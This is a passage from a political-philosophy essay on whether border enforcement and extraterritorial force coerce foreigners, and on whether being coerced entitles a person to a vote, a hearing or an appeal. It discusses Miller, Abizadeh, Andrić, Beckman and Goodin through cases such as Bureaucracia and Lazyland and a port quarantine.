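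Miller had criticised Hayek on the same grounds in *Market, State and Community* (1989). He wrote that someone who obeys a rule to avoid the penalty has been coerced, and that the plainest evidence of this is that the threat changed their behaviour.

The quotation is a problem for only part of what Miller says about hypothetical coercion. It applies to a Mexican who would like to cross the border but stays in Tijuana for fear of jail, because the threat has changed what he does, and not to the woman in Lusaka, who would have stayed at home anyway. Miller's main point about hypothetical coercion concerns people like her. He says that most of what the law forbids is conduct people would never contemplate, so the threats have no bearing on their autonomy. He could admit that the United States coerces the man in Tijuana and still deny that it coerces her.

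Nguyen thinks this has a strange result. If two states had the same border controls but nobody wanted to enter one of them, only the other would be coercing foreigners. Miller can accept this result, since two cells can have identical locks while only one of them holds a prisoner.

### The landowner and the servant

Miller's other example is a Scottish landowner who threatens that anyone who sets foot on his remote island will be shot. The landowner might be a menace to passing sailors, but it sounds absurd to say that he has invaded the autonomy of everyone in the world, when almost none of them want to go there.

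Abizadeh considers two reasons why it might sound absurd to say that preventing someone from doing one thing is coercion. The first is that perhaps a threat can't invade a person's independence if she doesn't want to do what it forbids. He rejects this with the example of the contented slave from his first paper, whom he now calls a happy servant. If she were independent merely because she didn't want to leave, a servant who did want to leave could become independent by learning to like her situation. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had made the same objection to defining freedom as the absence of obstacles to what one wants.

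Abizadeh uses the law against murder to answer the suggestion that the landowner's threat is harmless because people are so unlikely ever to want to land on his island. Canada threatens murderers with life imprisonment under section 235 of its Criminal Code. Abizadeh thinks he is no more likely to develop an interest in murdering someone than in landing on the island, but he still believes that the law subjects him to coercion and that Canada owes him a democratic justification for it.

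The servant is a strong counterexample to the view that wanting to stay makes a person independent. But she also lives in her master's house and under his orders, and would need his permission to start any other life, whereas the landowner controls only one island. Someone might reasonably think the servant lacks independence because her master controls so much of her life, and not just because he has threatened to beat her.

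The murder example is less conclusive because there are reasons besides the threat of prison to give a Canadian a say in the law against murder. The law protects him, he pays for the police who enforce it, and it belongs to a body of law that governs his whole life. Miller could accept all of these reasons without accepting that the threat of prison is also a reason to give citizens a vote.

Abizadeh's more serious worry is what Miller's distinction implies within a single state. On his reading of Miller, laws that require things need democratic justification, but laws that forbid things don't, as long as they leave people enough options. Most criminal law and much property law forbid things. A government could collect no taxes and conscript nobody, but ban one newspaper, one church and one political party. Its subjects would still have other newspapers, churches and parties to choose from.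 Very few democrats would say that such a government could rule without its subjects' participation, and Abizadeh doubts that Miller, whom he calls a staunch democratic theorist, believes it either.

Abizadeh also revises his 2008 claim that coercion always invades autonomy, which implied that even a fair and popular law against murder does so. In 2010 he says that coercion invades autonomy "presumptively", because people who helped to make a law on equal terms might not lose their independence by being subject to it. This makes it easier to explain how citizens differ from foreigners. Both may face the same force, but citizens share in deciding when the state may use it.

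### The neighbour at the door

Miller also describes an obnoxious neighbour who keeps trying to enter his house uninvited. Miller shuts the door, and if the man persists he calls the police, who use coercion to remove him. But Miller denies that he was coercing the neighbour by refusing to let him in, since the man could do anything else he liked. Surely Miller doesn't have to give him a vote on who may come into the house.

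Abizadeh agrees that the neighbour gets no vote on whether to let him in. A law normally needs democratic justification when people make it, not each time someone applies it. Canada's Criminal Code lets householders use as much force as they need to stop someone from forcing his way in. If the neighbour is Canadian, he can vote for the parliament that makes this law, campaign to change it and stand for election himself. Because he has had that opportunity, he can't demand a new decision each time a householder refuses to let him in.

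The example would be more telling if the neighbour couldn't vote. Suppose only homeowners could vote and he was a lodger. He would then have a democratic complaint about the law of trespass, but he still wouldn't have a right to walk into Miller's kitchen.

At a border, the same distinction means an immigration officer doesn't have to hold a vote on each passenger. If Abizadeh is right, the passenger is entitled to a share in making the rules the officer applies, but the officer may still turn her away under them.

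Nguyen objects that Abizadeh hasn't answered Miller's question, which was whether prevention needs a democratic justification at all. The objection is partly fair, since Abizadeh shows that the neighbour has a say in property law, but not that he has it because the law authorises force against him. But the example no longer helps Miller, because he and his neighbour can both help to make the law they live under, whereas a state and the foreigners it turns away have no common legislature. Abizadeh noted in 2008 that the United Nations recognises border control as a matter for individual states, but he denied that this amounts to democratic delegation.

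### Walls and guards

Miller's imaginary barrier is harder for Abizadeh to deal with, and he doesn't discuss it in his 2010 reply. By his definition it is coercive, because it restricts the space in which people can move. But he objected to force because it uses a person's body for someone else's purposes, and a wall doesn't do that. The traveller can turn round and go anywhere else she likes. If she were shut inside a wall, she would be a prisoner, and imprisonment is Abizadeh's own standard example of a coercive act. The two walls differ in how much of the world they leave open to her. So for a bare wall, the number of remaining options does seem to matter, as Miller says.

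Few borders are just a wall, however. Miller later wrote in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016) that the authorities who exclude an immigrant aren't trying to direct his life, even if they frustrate his wishes. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, illustrates the distinction between coercion and prevention with two uses of a gun. A robber who puts a gun to your head and demands your wallet coerces you. On Miller's account, someone who points a gun at you and tells you to leave his wallet alone only prevents you from touching it, since you can walk away. Many readers will take the second case as an argument against the distinction.

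Mendoza worries mainly about what the distinction might excuse. In 1994 the United States adopted a strategy called "prevention through deterrence", which aimed to make illegal entry so difficult and dangerous that people wouldn't attempt it. The migration scholar Wayne Cornelius wrote in 2005 that at least 3,218 migrants had died trying to cross from Mexico since 1995. He estimated that the strategy had been more than ten times deadlier to Mexican migrants than the Berlin Wall was to East Germans in its 28 years. Mendoza argues that Miller has to class the strategy as prevention, because nobody forced the migrants into the desert and they could have stayed where they were.

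Miller can still object to the strategy. He thinks prevention needs a justification too, and one can condemn a government for knowingly driving people towards their deaths without deciding whether it coerced them. But the case shows that his distinction is of little help in judging which border policies are acceptable.

In *Dangerous Daydreams* (Blog of the APA, 2024), the political theorist Edward Hall objects to Miller's claim that closing borders is "properly understood as preventative". Hall argues that Miller has shown at most that a state could close its border without coercion. Since states mostly close their borders by coercive means, such as intercepting boats and detaining people, Hall sees no reason to define the practice by an unusual case.

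Some border controls involve no visible force. Many states fine airlines that carry passengers without the right papers and make them pay to fly those passengers home. An airline clerk then refuses to let a woman board in her own country. Bloom and Risse call this hidden coercion. The airline has to guess who the state would turn away, so it may refuse people the state would have admitted. Bloom and Risse argue that such fines are unjustifiable even if states may use force at their borders, partly because the fines make it hard to tell who is coercing whom.

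### If prevention by force is coercion

Abizadeh is more convincing about threats of force, as the version of the Jane example with a gun shows, so most real border enforcement is coercive towards people who try to cross or would like to. Miller has a good case about bare walls, and neither of them has settled whether threats coerce people who would never have done the forbidden thing. But Miller can accept that most border enforcement is coercive and still deny that coercion entitles anyone to a vote.

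In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, Miller still thinks that excluding someone isn't normally coercive, although enforcing the exclusion may be. He adds that people may use coercion for legitimate ends, such as defending their rights, without including those they coerce in the demos that authorises it. His example is a club where women can swim and exercise away from men. A few men keep trying to get in, so the club hires guards, who sometimes throw them out by force. Miller asks why anyone would think these men should have a say in the club's policies.

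Nobody has to think so, for the reason Abizadeh gave about the neighbour. Although the men can't vote in the club, they can vote on the laws that allow it to exclude them and that limit what its guards may do.

Miller also compares states to universities, which turn down applicants without giving them a vote on admissions. A rejection letter isn't force, so Miller uses the comparison to argue against giving a say to everyone whom a decision affects. He expects the reply that applicants can at least vote for the government that regulates universities. He answers that governments may properly set only general limits, such as forbidding racial discrimination, and shouldn't stop a university from teaching classics. International law, he says, sets similar limits on immigration policy and leaves the rest to each state. But applicants had a vote on the limits that universities must follow, and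 it is much harder to say that would-be immigrants had one on international law.

Miller therefore needs to show that citizens have a right to decide about immigration by themselves. He bases this right on the value of a people's control over its own future. If a country votes for a railway that will take ten years to build, he thinks the people who pay for it should be, as far as possible, the people who later ride on it. Immigration changes who those riders will be. Even a small group of newcomers can tip a close vote, and Miller mentions a referendum on Quebec's independence that failed by 54,288 votes.

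He denies that a migrant's strong interest in entering can by itself outweigh such a right. Suppose he owns a wood that he regards purely as an investment, while his neighbour is a keen ecologist who longs to look after it. The neighbour cares far more about the wood, but that doesn't entitle him to come in and thin the trees. This is a fair point about property, but it presupposes a law that determines who owns the wood, and Abizadeh objects that foreigners had no part in making the corresponding rules about borders.

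*Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* observes that Miller and Abizadeh both treat coercion as an intrusion on a person's autonomy that needs special justification. A Kantian would reject that starting point. For Kant, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, and the authority to use coercion is part of what it means to have rights. On this view, showing that border controls are coercive doesn't yet show that they need special justification, and it leaves open whether a rule that one side makes alone can count as a law for everyone.

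Abizadeh doesn't need to win the argument about coercion either. He points out that one can believe, on grounds other than coercion, that people subject to a law should have a share in making it. Miller's later paper *Authority and Immigration* (2021) makes this alternative harder for him to dismiss. It starts from the fact that states claim authority over people they haven't admitted and expect them to comply with immigration law. Miller doesn't think migrants consent to this by applying for entry, and appeals instead to the natural duty of justice, which people have whether or not they have agreed to it. A wall can keep people out without requiring them to obey anything. But if the woman in Lusaka has a duty to obey American immigration law, she can ask why she has no part in making it, even if nobody has ever coerced her.

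## Who counts as subject to a state's power?

The woman in Lusaka could object to American immigration law because American officers are ready to use force against her, or because the United States expects her to obey a law she had no part in making. Supporters of the all-subjected principle disagree about which objection should earn a person a say. The first counts under Andrić's coercion version (ASP-C), which requires that the coercion come from the state that implements the decision. The second counts under his legal version (ASP-L), on which the people a decision legally binds should have a say. He also considers a normal-subjection version (ASP*), on which a person should have a say if and only if the decision comes from a state to whose decisions she is normally subject, in either sense.

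A fourth version is based on authority. *The Boundaries of Democracy* (Beckman 2023) counts people as subject to a state if the state claims the right to direct them and expects them to comply for that reason. A chess federation can have subjects in this sense even though it can't imprison anyone. A mugger has none, because he doesn't claim that his victim has a duty to hand over her purse.

Dietrich (2023), in *Who are the people?*, shows that whether would-be migrants get a say depends on how we define subjection to a state's power. Abizadeh's coercion version gives them a say, but Beckman's version doesn't, because he thinks a state claims authority only over people inside its territory.

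Miller once accepted the coercion version too. Andrić quotes a 2009 paper in which Miller wrote that "being coerced by a demos does generate a claim for inclusion". This helps to explain why Miller argued so hard a year later that border controls aren't coercive. If they were, he would have had to accept that foreigners have a claim to a say. By the time he wrote about the women's club and its guards, he no longer thought that coercion always creates such a claim.

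### Laws that claim to bind everyone

On 31 July 2020, Samuel Chu, an American citizen, learned in Los Angeles that he was wanted in Hong Kong. He hadn't been there since 2019, before the law he was accused of breaking came into force. Resar uses his case in *Self-Protection in World Society* to introduce Article 38 of the Hong Kong National Security Law, which extends the law to what anyone does anywhere in the world.

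The Chinese government defends Article 38 under the protective principle of international law, which allows a state to legislate for foreigners abroad when they threaten its security or essential interests. Resar objects that the principle sets almost no limit, since a state can extend its laws further by defining its interests more broadly. A state may not send its police into another country to enforce such a law, but it can ask that country to hand the suspect over.

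The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2016 that laws like this make the legal version far more inclusive than its supporters think. He and Arrhenius develop the point in a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, edited by Bowman (2022), suggesting that a person is subject to a law if the courts could hold her answerable for breaking it, even if she is unlikely to break it. States have long claimed the right to try pirates of any nationality, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. In the opening chapter of Fung and Gray's collection, Goodin adds laws against counterfeiting a state's currency and concludes that a great many foreigners should have a vote, at least on those laws.

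Many people preferred the all-subjected principle to the all-affected principle because they thought only the all-affected principle would give the whole world a vote in each country's elections.

Andrić accepts Goodin's conclusion but doesn't see it as a problem, since he thinks such laws conflict with democracy when the people they bind have no say. The state can easily avoid the conflict by not making them. On this view, Hong Kong doesn't have to let Chu vote from Los Angeles if it doesn't make laws that bind him there.

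A state cannot avoid the all-affected principle in this way, at least in the version Goodin defends. He gives a say to anyone whom any possible option could make better or worse off, including options nobody has proposed. Even a state that made no laws would have to give everyone in the world a vote, because the laws it could have made could have affected them.

Andrić's answer is a good one, and it also works for the coercion version. A state that doesn't want to give foreigners a say can avoid owing them one by not coercing them. The answer is harder to accept for laws against torture or genocide, because many people want states to apply those laws to everyone.

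Beckman rejects Goodin's argument at an earlier step by denying that people in Chu's position are subject to the foreign state. He points out that states often limit even their broadest claims. Swedish law, for example, makes sex with a child a crime wherever it happens, but the Swedish authorities prosecute only suspects who are in Sweden. Goodin could reply that a law can bind people nobody will prosecute. Beckman agrees, but his main argument is about what it means to claim authority.

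A state that claims authority over a person claims that its law overrides whatever anyone else tells her to do. Two states can't both have final authority over her, so Beckman asks whose courts and officials can settle what she must do. His example is Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, whom British police arrested in London in 1998 because a Spanish prosecutor wanted to try him. Spanish law allowed trials of foreigners for crimes against humanity committed abroad. But British judges had to decide whether the Spanish request was valid in Britain, and the British government eventually released him on grounds of ill health. Beckman concludes that Pinochet was subject to Britain's authority and not to Spain's.

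Beckman treats American sanctions in the same way. The French bank BNP Paribas paid the United States billions of dollars for breaching sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. He thinks this payment doesn't show that the bank was subject to American authority, since it had strong business reasons to stay on good terms with the United States. The European Union has even forbidden its courts to give effect to some American claims of this kind. On his account, no state can subject anyone outside its territory to its authority.

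Beckman may well be right that American courts ultimately decide what Chu must do in Los Angeles. But Chu says he can't return to Hong Kong without facing arrest, and he would presumably also have to avoid any country willing to hand him over. Beckman could class the threat of arrest as an incentive, like the bank's wish to keep its American business, but a threat of imprisonment is still what Abizadeh means by a coercive threat. Beckman's argument therefore limits who is subject to a state's authority, but not whom the state coerces.

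### How far an ordinary law reaches

A law need not mention foreigners to raise Goodin's problem. British law requires drivers to make sure that a child in the front seat is wearing a belt. One can read this as binding only people who drive in Britain with a child in front. One can also read it as binding everyone in the world to a conditional duty, which is to belt the child *if* they ever drive in Britain with one in front. Let *y* mean that a person is driving in Britain with a child in front, let *p* mean that the child is wearing a belt, and let O mean "the law requires that". The two readings are then:

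- Narrow scope: for every person, *y* → O(*p*)
- Wide scope: for every person, O(*y* → *p*)

On the wide reading, the woman in Lusaka is subject to British road law and complies with it by staying in Zambia. The legal version would then give her a vote on that law and on nearly every other law in the world.

This is awkward for Abizadeh, who wants to give foreigners a say over border laws but not over other countries' seat belt laws. In 2021 he argued for reading the territorial limits of ordinary laws narrowly. His test is to imagine that a state pays people for complying with a law. If the law against murder bound everyone, the state would owe money to every person on earth who hadn't killed anybody, which Abizadeh finds absurd. Beckman objects that states hardly ever pay people to obey the law, and that someone could accept that everyone would deserve the money.

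Reading every condition narrowly would take votes away from citizens. As Goodin and Arrhenius point out in Bowman's collection, a person who never drives would have no say on seat belts. When Saudi Arabia banned women from driving, the legal version would have given only women a vote on the ban. By the same reasoning, only foreigners would have had a vote on a British law that required them to register with the police. Goodin and Arrhenius therefore consider giving the territorial limits narrow scope and all the other conditions wide scope. Everyone in the country would then have a vote on all of its laws, and hardly anyone outside it would have a vote on any of them. This comes closest to what states already do, but Goodin and Arrhenius object that supporters of the principle would be assuming the result they had set out to prove.

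Inoue (2024), in *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*, wants to keep Abizadeh's conclusion about borders but doesn't think the narrow reading can support it. He proposes two conditions, either of which is enough to entitle someone to a vote. One corresponds to the narrow reading and the other to a qualified form of the wide one.

All of these proposals are about how to read a law, so they do not help when a state uses force against foreigners without making any law for them.

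### Bureaucracia and Lazyland

Andrić defends the all-subjected principle against Goodin but eventually rejects it because of his own example. Bureaucracia has a detailed traffic law. The people of Lazyland admire it and, to save themselves the work, pass a law making Bureaucracia's traffic law valid in Lazyland too. Bureaucracia then considers adding a speed limit on its motorways. The Lazylanders hate the idea and want to vote against it.

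If Bureaucracia adopts the limit, it will legally bind every driver in Lazyland, so the legal version gives the Lazylanders a vote in Bureaucracia. Andrić thinks this is plainly wrong, because the Bureaucracians are only running their own roads and nobody made the Lazylanders copy them. He compares the Lazylanders to a man who has decided to copy everything another man does. If the other man buys a red hat, the copier has to buy one too, even if he would have liked a blue one, but the other man doesn't have to consult him.

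A defender of the legal version could say that the speed limit binds the Lazylanders only indirectly, through Lazyland's own law. Andrić replies that much law binds people indirectly. A judge's sentence, for example, is valid only because another law gives the judge the power to pass it, yet democrats still think the sentence needs authority from the people.

The coercion version can avoid this result, because Bureaucracia has no officers in Lazyland and so exposes nobody there to coercion. Andrić therefore changes the example so that the two countries agree to let Bureaucracian police patrol Lazyland's motorways and fine anyone who breaks Bureaucracia's traffic law. Bureaucracia now enforces its own law against the Lazylanders, so the coercion version also gives them a vote on its speed limit. Andrić thinks this result is just as wrong, and for the same reason.

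Andrić rejects the objection that the police in Lazyland implement only Lazyland's law, and not Bureaucracia's, because it would prove too much. The objection assumes that officers who apply a law implement only the higher law that makes it valid. If so, Bureaucracia's police would implement only the constitution when they stop a driver in their own country, and Bureaucracians would have no claim to vote on their own speed limit.

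Both cases depend on the Lazylanders having invited Bureaucracia in. They can vote to repeal their one law or to cancel the agreement about the police. The obvious repair is an exception for power that people have accepted through their own democratic decisions. Andrić considers a similar suggestion, that the Lazylanders have authorised the Bureaucracians to legislate for them. He rejects it, partly because the Lazylanders never elected the Bureaucracians and have no legal means of holding them responsible. But the exception requires only that the Lazylanders had a say in whether to let the Bureaucracians in, not that the Bureaucracians represent them.

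With this exception, Andrić's cases do little to weaken the coercion version, and they don't support a state that uses force uninvited. They would be relevant if State B's own elected government asked State A to shut down the laboratory. The engineers might then have a complaint, but mainly about how their own government had made its decision.

Andrić also gives a variant without the invitation, in which the Bureaucracians decide that their traffic law binds people in Lazyland and send police to patrol the motorways there. He says this is democratically impermissible because one people is governing another. The legal and coercion versions both give the Lazylanders a say, as they should.

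Under the normal-subjection version, the Lazylanders would have no claim even while foreign police were fining them on their own roads, because they aren't normally subject to Bureaucracia's decisions. Andrić adds that this version can also include too many people. Suppose a federal government makes an exceptional law that doesn't apply in one of its member states. The citizens of that state are normally subject to the federal government, so they would get a vote on a law that only other people have to obey.

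### Two masters and a prison

James agrees with Abizadeh that border controls are coercive, but he thinks Abizadeh misuses the words "subject to". He takes Abizadeh's example of a happy servant and adds a second master with a servant of his own. The first servant is subject to her own master, even if she is content. The second master's threats are equally terrifying, but they don't concern her. If she runs away and asks the second master to take her in, and he drives her off by force, he coerces her. James denies that the second master was already coercing her before she set out.

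James's other example comes from his own life. He used to teach in a maximum-security prison, where he had to send in personal details before he could visit and then pass through metal detectors and pat-downs. He found this more coercive than any border he has crossed. He now lives in a town with a maximum-security prison, and he doesn't think it subjects him to anything when he merely cycles past. He says he would become subject to its power only if a court sentenced him or he took steps to go in.

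James draws the same conclusion about borders. He grants that border laws reach some way beyond the border, because travellers have to apply for visas long before they arrive. But he argues that these laws don't reach a Zambian who has no plans to travel, just as Colombia's law against abortion doesn't reach a pregnant woman in Ontario. He compares the Zambian to someone who doesn't need to avoid a fist because it is swung miles away.

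James's account is reasonable for people who stay in their own country when the foreign state doesn't act outside its borders. It is a better answer to Abizadeh than Miller's, since James doesn't have to deny that armed guards coerce people. It leaves some hard cases, such as the Zambian engineer on the secret list. Still, many people will agree with James that the woman in Lusaka isn't yet subject to the foreign state's power while she has no thought of leaving.

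But the examples work differently when the state goes to the outsider. Suppose the second master crosses the road at night and burns down the hut where the first servant sleeps. She has never approached him or wanted anything from him, but it would be strange to conclude that she is not subject to his power. The same goes for a prison whose guards drive into town and seize a cyclist. James allows for something like this, because a court can sentence a man to prison without his taking any step towards it.

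For James, what matters is whether a state's power can reach a person. People usually come within reach by approaching the state, but a missile can reach them from farther away than a border guard can. James says in a note that some states can do a great deal to others, and that the United States, for example, can affect Grenada far more than Grenada can affect it. He thinks this supports his view that the legitimacy of border coercion should depend partly on how powerful a state is. His argument defends Grenada's border guards, but not a powerful state that attacks people in their own country.

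Reach alone, however, would include too many people. A state with long-range missiles can hit almost anyone on earth, and hardly anybody thinks this makes everyone its subject. Abizadeh's account also requires that the state have used, threatened or authorised force against the person. A fisherman in a distant country is within range of the missiles, but nobody has authorised an attack on him. If State A's government has approved a strike on a particular building, the people who work there meet this condition, even if they know nothing about the strike.

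### A single act of force

Suppose State A bombs the data centre once, without giving anyone in State B orders or claiming that anyone there has a duty to obey it. One of the engineers is at her desk during the raid and survives. None of these writers discusses such a raid, so the table applies their definitions to it. The table also shows how the answers change if State A instead threatens to bomb any such project, or passes a law that forbids such projects everywhere.

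| Version of the principle | Is she subject to a single raid? | To a standing threat of raids? | To a law that forbids the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | No | No | Yes |
| Coercion | Yes | Yes | Yes, if State A can enforce it |
| Normal subjection | No | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Authority | No | No | No, because she is outside State A's territory |

Under the legal version, she has no say over the raid because the raid imposes no legal duty on her. She has none under the authority version either, because State A used force against her without claiming a right to direct her. Under the normal-subjection version, she has no say because State A's decisions don't normally bind or coerce her, and one night of coercion doesn't change what is normal. Only the coercion version gives her a say. Andrić's definition of it requires that the state implementing the decision expose her to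 coercion, but not that it do so more than once or under any rule.

The legal version oddly implies that State A owes the engineers a say if it passes a law against the project, publishes it and gives them a year to comply, but not if it bombs them without warning. A government could therefore escape the principle by skipping the steps that give people a chance to protect themselves.

Supporters of the legal and authority versions can reply that democracy is about who makes the rules, and that bombing people isn't a way of ruling them. If bandits burn down a farm, the farmer objects to losing her farm, not to having had no vote in the gang. On this view the bombing may be a terrible injustice, but it isn't undemocratic. Beckman would probably agree, since he says that coercion alone doesn't make a decision a concern of democracy.

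This is a serious reply, and Andrić's reasoning gives it some support. He objects to the uninvited police because they *govern* the Lazylanders, and they enforce a law as well as using force. It is less clear that he would say the same about Bureaucracian aircraft that destroyed one of Lazyland's bridges and flew home. Abizadeh defends the coercion version for a different reason. He objects to one person being at the mercy of another's will, and a raid can put the engineer in that position without any rule. Someone who thinks democracy concerns only government has an obvious ground for excluding her, but someone who accepts Abizadeh's reason does not.

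A single act can also have the effect of a standing rule. A laboratory can rebuild a data centre, so if State A wants to stop the project and not just delay it, the engineers have to believe that it will bomb them again. State A may want them to believe this even if it never says so. The raid then works much like a law against building the machine, with bombing as the penalty. This fits the account of the nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin, who explained law as a sovereign's commands backed by sanctions. Beckman rejects Austin's account because it leaves out the claim to legitimate authority. But a threat may restrict an engineer as much as a law would, whether or not State A claims to be entitled to her obedience.

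In Bowman's collection, Goodin and Arrhenius notice a related gap in the legal version. A state can go to war, close its borders or declare an emergency without passing any law. These decisions expose its people to harm, and people seem to need democratic control over such decisions for the same reason that they need it over laws. Goodin and Arrhenius are thinking of a state's own people, but the point applies at least as well to the people it attacks. They suspect that being affected is what matters in such cases. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), the later version of their paper, they suggest treating the all-subjected principle as one part of the all-affected principle.

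A supporter of the coercion version can count bombing people as subjecting them to coercion and still reject the wider principle that everyone who suffers from a foreign decision should have a say in it. She would need that principle only for harm done without force, such as the losses of foreign farmers when a state leaves a trade agreement.

Other writers have tried to narrow the coercion version so that brief contact with a state isn't enough. They are mostly worried about tourists, who must obey the laws of the country they visit or face arrest. The political theorist Eva Erman requires that a state subject people to its decisions "systematically and over time", which would exclude both tourists and the engineer. Dietrich objects that the requirement is ad hoc. If coercion calls for a say because it reduces a person's autonomy, then every coercive law calls for one, however rarely it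 applies to her.

Erman bases the requirement on the view that taking part in democracy means sharing in the whole series of decisions made over the years, not voting on each one separately. This explains why it would be odd to give a tourist a vote. It is a weaker reason for ignoring someone whom a state has bombed, because the harm from a single decision can last for the rest of that person's life.

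In 2009 Miller suggested a different kind of threshold: outsiders have a claim if a demos applies all or a significant portion of its laws to them. In Bowman's collection, Goodin and Arrhenius reply that counting laws is a poor measure, because the few laws that apply to someone may be the ones with the heaviest penalties. A raid is an extreme case, since it applies none of State A's laws to the engineer but could still have killed her.

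They think it more plausible that people can be subject to a state's power to a greater or lesser degree, and they propose several ways to measure this. One is time. By that measure, a tourist is less subject than a resident, and the engineer is perhaps less subject than either. Another is the number of steps a person would have to take before the state could act against her. A Swede could break a ban on running betting sites in Sweden just by opening one, while an Australian might have to move there first. By this measure, the engineer is more subject than any would-be migrant, because State A can bomb her without her taking any steps. Neither measure gives a reason to deny that she is subject to State A, though the shortness of the raid might be a reason to give her a smaller say than a lifelong resident.

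## Does being coerced entitle a person to a vote, or to something less?

If a raid is too brief to entitle the engineer to a full say in State A's decisions, perhaps it entitles her to something less than a say. A case without bombs is easier to judge. Suppose a ship docks after a cholera outbreak and the port's doctor locks up a foreign sailor for two weeks. Even Miller would presumably call this coercion, since a locked room leaves the sailor almost no options. Yet few people would think he should vote in the port's elections, or even on its quarantine law.

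The port could owe him any of several things:

1. **Reasons he could accept** as a free equal, whether or not anyone tells him. The port has such reasons if he may really be carrying cholera and two weeks is no longer than necessary.
2. **Reasons that someone gives him.** The doctor explains, in a language he understands, why she is holding him.
3. **A hearing.** He can tell her that he joined the ship after the outbreak, and she has to consider this before she decides.
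4. **A right to contest the decision and claim compensation.** A judge who doesn't answer to the doctor can release him, and can make the port pay his lost wages if she was wrong.
5. **A vote**, or some other share in making the quarantine law.

No writer in this dispute uses exactly this scale, but Abizadeh contrasts its two ends, hypothetical and actual justification. He mentions that many states already let foreigners claim asylum and challenge a refusal of entry in court. But he doesn't think these rights are enough, because they only limit a power that citizens still regard as theirs alone.

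### Why coercion might call for a vote

Abizadeh's two arguments from autonomy to a share in the decision support different positions on the scale. If people need a say to protect them from whoever coerces them, a judge protects the sailor much better than a vote does. One vote among a hundred thousand wouldn't get him out of the room, and he will be back at sea before the next election. Votes do protect groups over time, however. If no politician ever needs a sailor's vote, the port may never give sailors a right of appeal.

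If people instead need to see themselves as authors of the laws that coerce them, even a fair judge can't make that possible. Maring (2018), in *Uncovering a Tension*, calls this a roughly Rousseauvian view of democracy and points out that committed democrats needn't share it. Some value democracy because many people deliberating together tend to make wiser decisions. They have no reason to think a law defective merely because someone subject to it had no part in making it.

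Maring thinks these democrats should include foreigners anyway. He argues that when people are trying to find the right answer, nationality is no reason to exclude someone, and a person with an excellent point deserves a hearing even if she has nothing at stake. He thinks this openness includes a vote, but his reasoning supports a hearing more clearly. The sailor knows when he joined the ship, so the doctor will probably make a better decision if she listens to him. This reasoning also has nothing to do with coercion, since an epidemiologist in Geneva whom the port has never coerced might have an even better claim to be heard.

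Abizadeh compares his view to that of Philip Pettit and other republicans, who think that power doesn't dominate people if they can force whoever holds it to follow their shared interests. Pettit gives contestation a large role in this. He thinks citizens should be able to act as the law's authors, through elections, and also as its editors, by challenging what officials decide. If a judge can release the sailor and fine the port, the doctor has good reason to take the sailor's interests seriously. So even on a view close to Abizadeh's, a strong right of appeal gives people some of the control that a vote would.

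An appeal can't do all of this, because a judge normally has to apply the law as it stands. If the quarantine law lets the port hold foreign sailors for six months and local ones for a week, the judge may find that a foreign sailor has been held for only five months and send him back to his room. The sailor then has a complaint against the people who wrote the law. This is the best reason for thinking that coercion sometimes entitles a person to more than an appeal.

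### Rights before votes

In a 2011 reply to Abizadeh, the philosopher Ben Saunders argued that the requirements of democracy give no practical guidance until we also consider other values, such as rights. He also denied that being subject to coercion entitles anyone to a democratic justification.

An example from Robert Nozick helps explain the first claim. Four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice will affect them all deeply, but only she has the right to make it, and nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. We have to know who has which rights before we can tell whether a matter is suitable for a vote.

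Rights also limit what a vote can justify. A chapter on immigration in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), part of Fung and Gray's collection, considers temporary workers who would give up basic legal rights for a better chance of admission. Desperate people will agree to almost anything, so their agreement doesn't make the bargain acceptable. Similarly, giving sailors a vote wouldn't make it acceptable for the port to whip those who complained.

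Abizadeh can accept all this and answer that people disagree about which rights they have. He argues that the group deciding whether to recognise a right to move freely between countries has to include the foreigners who assert it. Nozick's example helps his case. The chapter in *Membership within and beyond Borders* points out that when Nozick published the example, in the early 1970s, the law barred the woman from marrying another woman, so other people had already limited the choice that was supposedly hers alone. It therefore isn't always possible to settle everyone's rights before asking who should have a vote.

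Still, people can settle a disagreement about rights without voting on it. Neighbours who quarrel over a fence go to a judge so that neither of them decides the dispute alone. A state that coerces a foreigner and also decides what his rights are is judging its own case. Saunders's first claim therefore weakens the argument for starting with a vote but leaves a strong argument for an independent hearing.

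His second claim is stronger than it first appears. States coerce children by making them go to school, and can lock them up for serious crimes, but don't let them vote. Some courts do give a child a hearing, by asking which parent she would rather live with. Abizadeh could reply that young children lack the mental capacities that Raz's first condition requires. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it means that coercion alone doesn't give a person a claim to vote.

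Even the least demanding item on the scale has critics. If a father believes that his daughter is his property, the police may surely still stop him from forcing her to marry, although none of his beliefs gives him a reason to accept this. Philosophers who think coercion must be justifiable to the person coerced usually answer that he would accept it if he reasoned better or held liberal values. The philosopher Van Schoelandt argues that neither answer works within their own project. He concludes that coercion can be permissible without any justification to the person coerced, and that such justification matters because it is part of what makes a certain kind of moral community.

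Abizadeh's formula depends on what the father could accept as a free and equal person, so it sets aside much of what he actually believes. Van Schoelandt would probably regard this as a disguised requirement of liberal values. But even if nobody can find a reason that the father would accept, the police still need a good reason for what they do, and one that gives his interests some weight. They may stop the wedding, for example, but they may not break his legs to prevent it.

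### Coercion without control

Wellman questions whether political coercion is legitimate only if everyone coerced has democratic control over it, and it is easy to see why. Suppose a geologist from Chile gets drunk at a Norwegian research station in Antarctica and heads for the door in a blizzard, so the cook locks him in his room for the night. They share no legislature, but nobody would think that made it wrong for her to lock him in. She does owe him an explanation in the morning, and perhaps an apology if he was only going to the next hut.

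Abizadeh could say that the cook isn't exercising political power. But suppose the Norwegians then make a rule that lets them lock up any guest who seems drunk to them. An apology the next morning is no longer enough, because the Chileans are now complaining that the Norwegians alone decide who counts as drunk and what happens to those guests. The guests could reasonably ask for a share in making the rule, or at least for someone else to check how the Norwegians use it. Wellman's doubt is therefore convincing about single acts in an emergency but much less so about standing rules.

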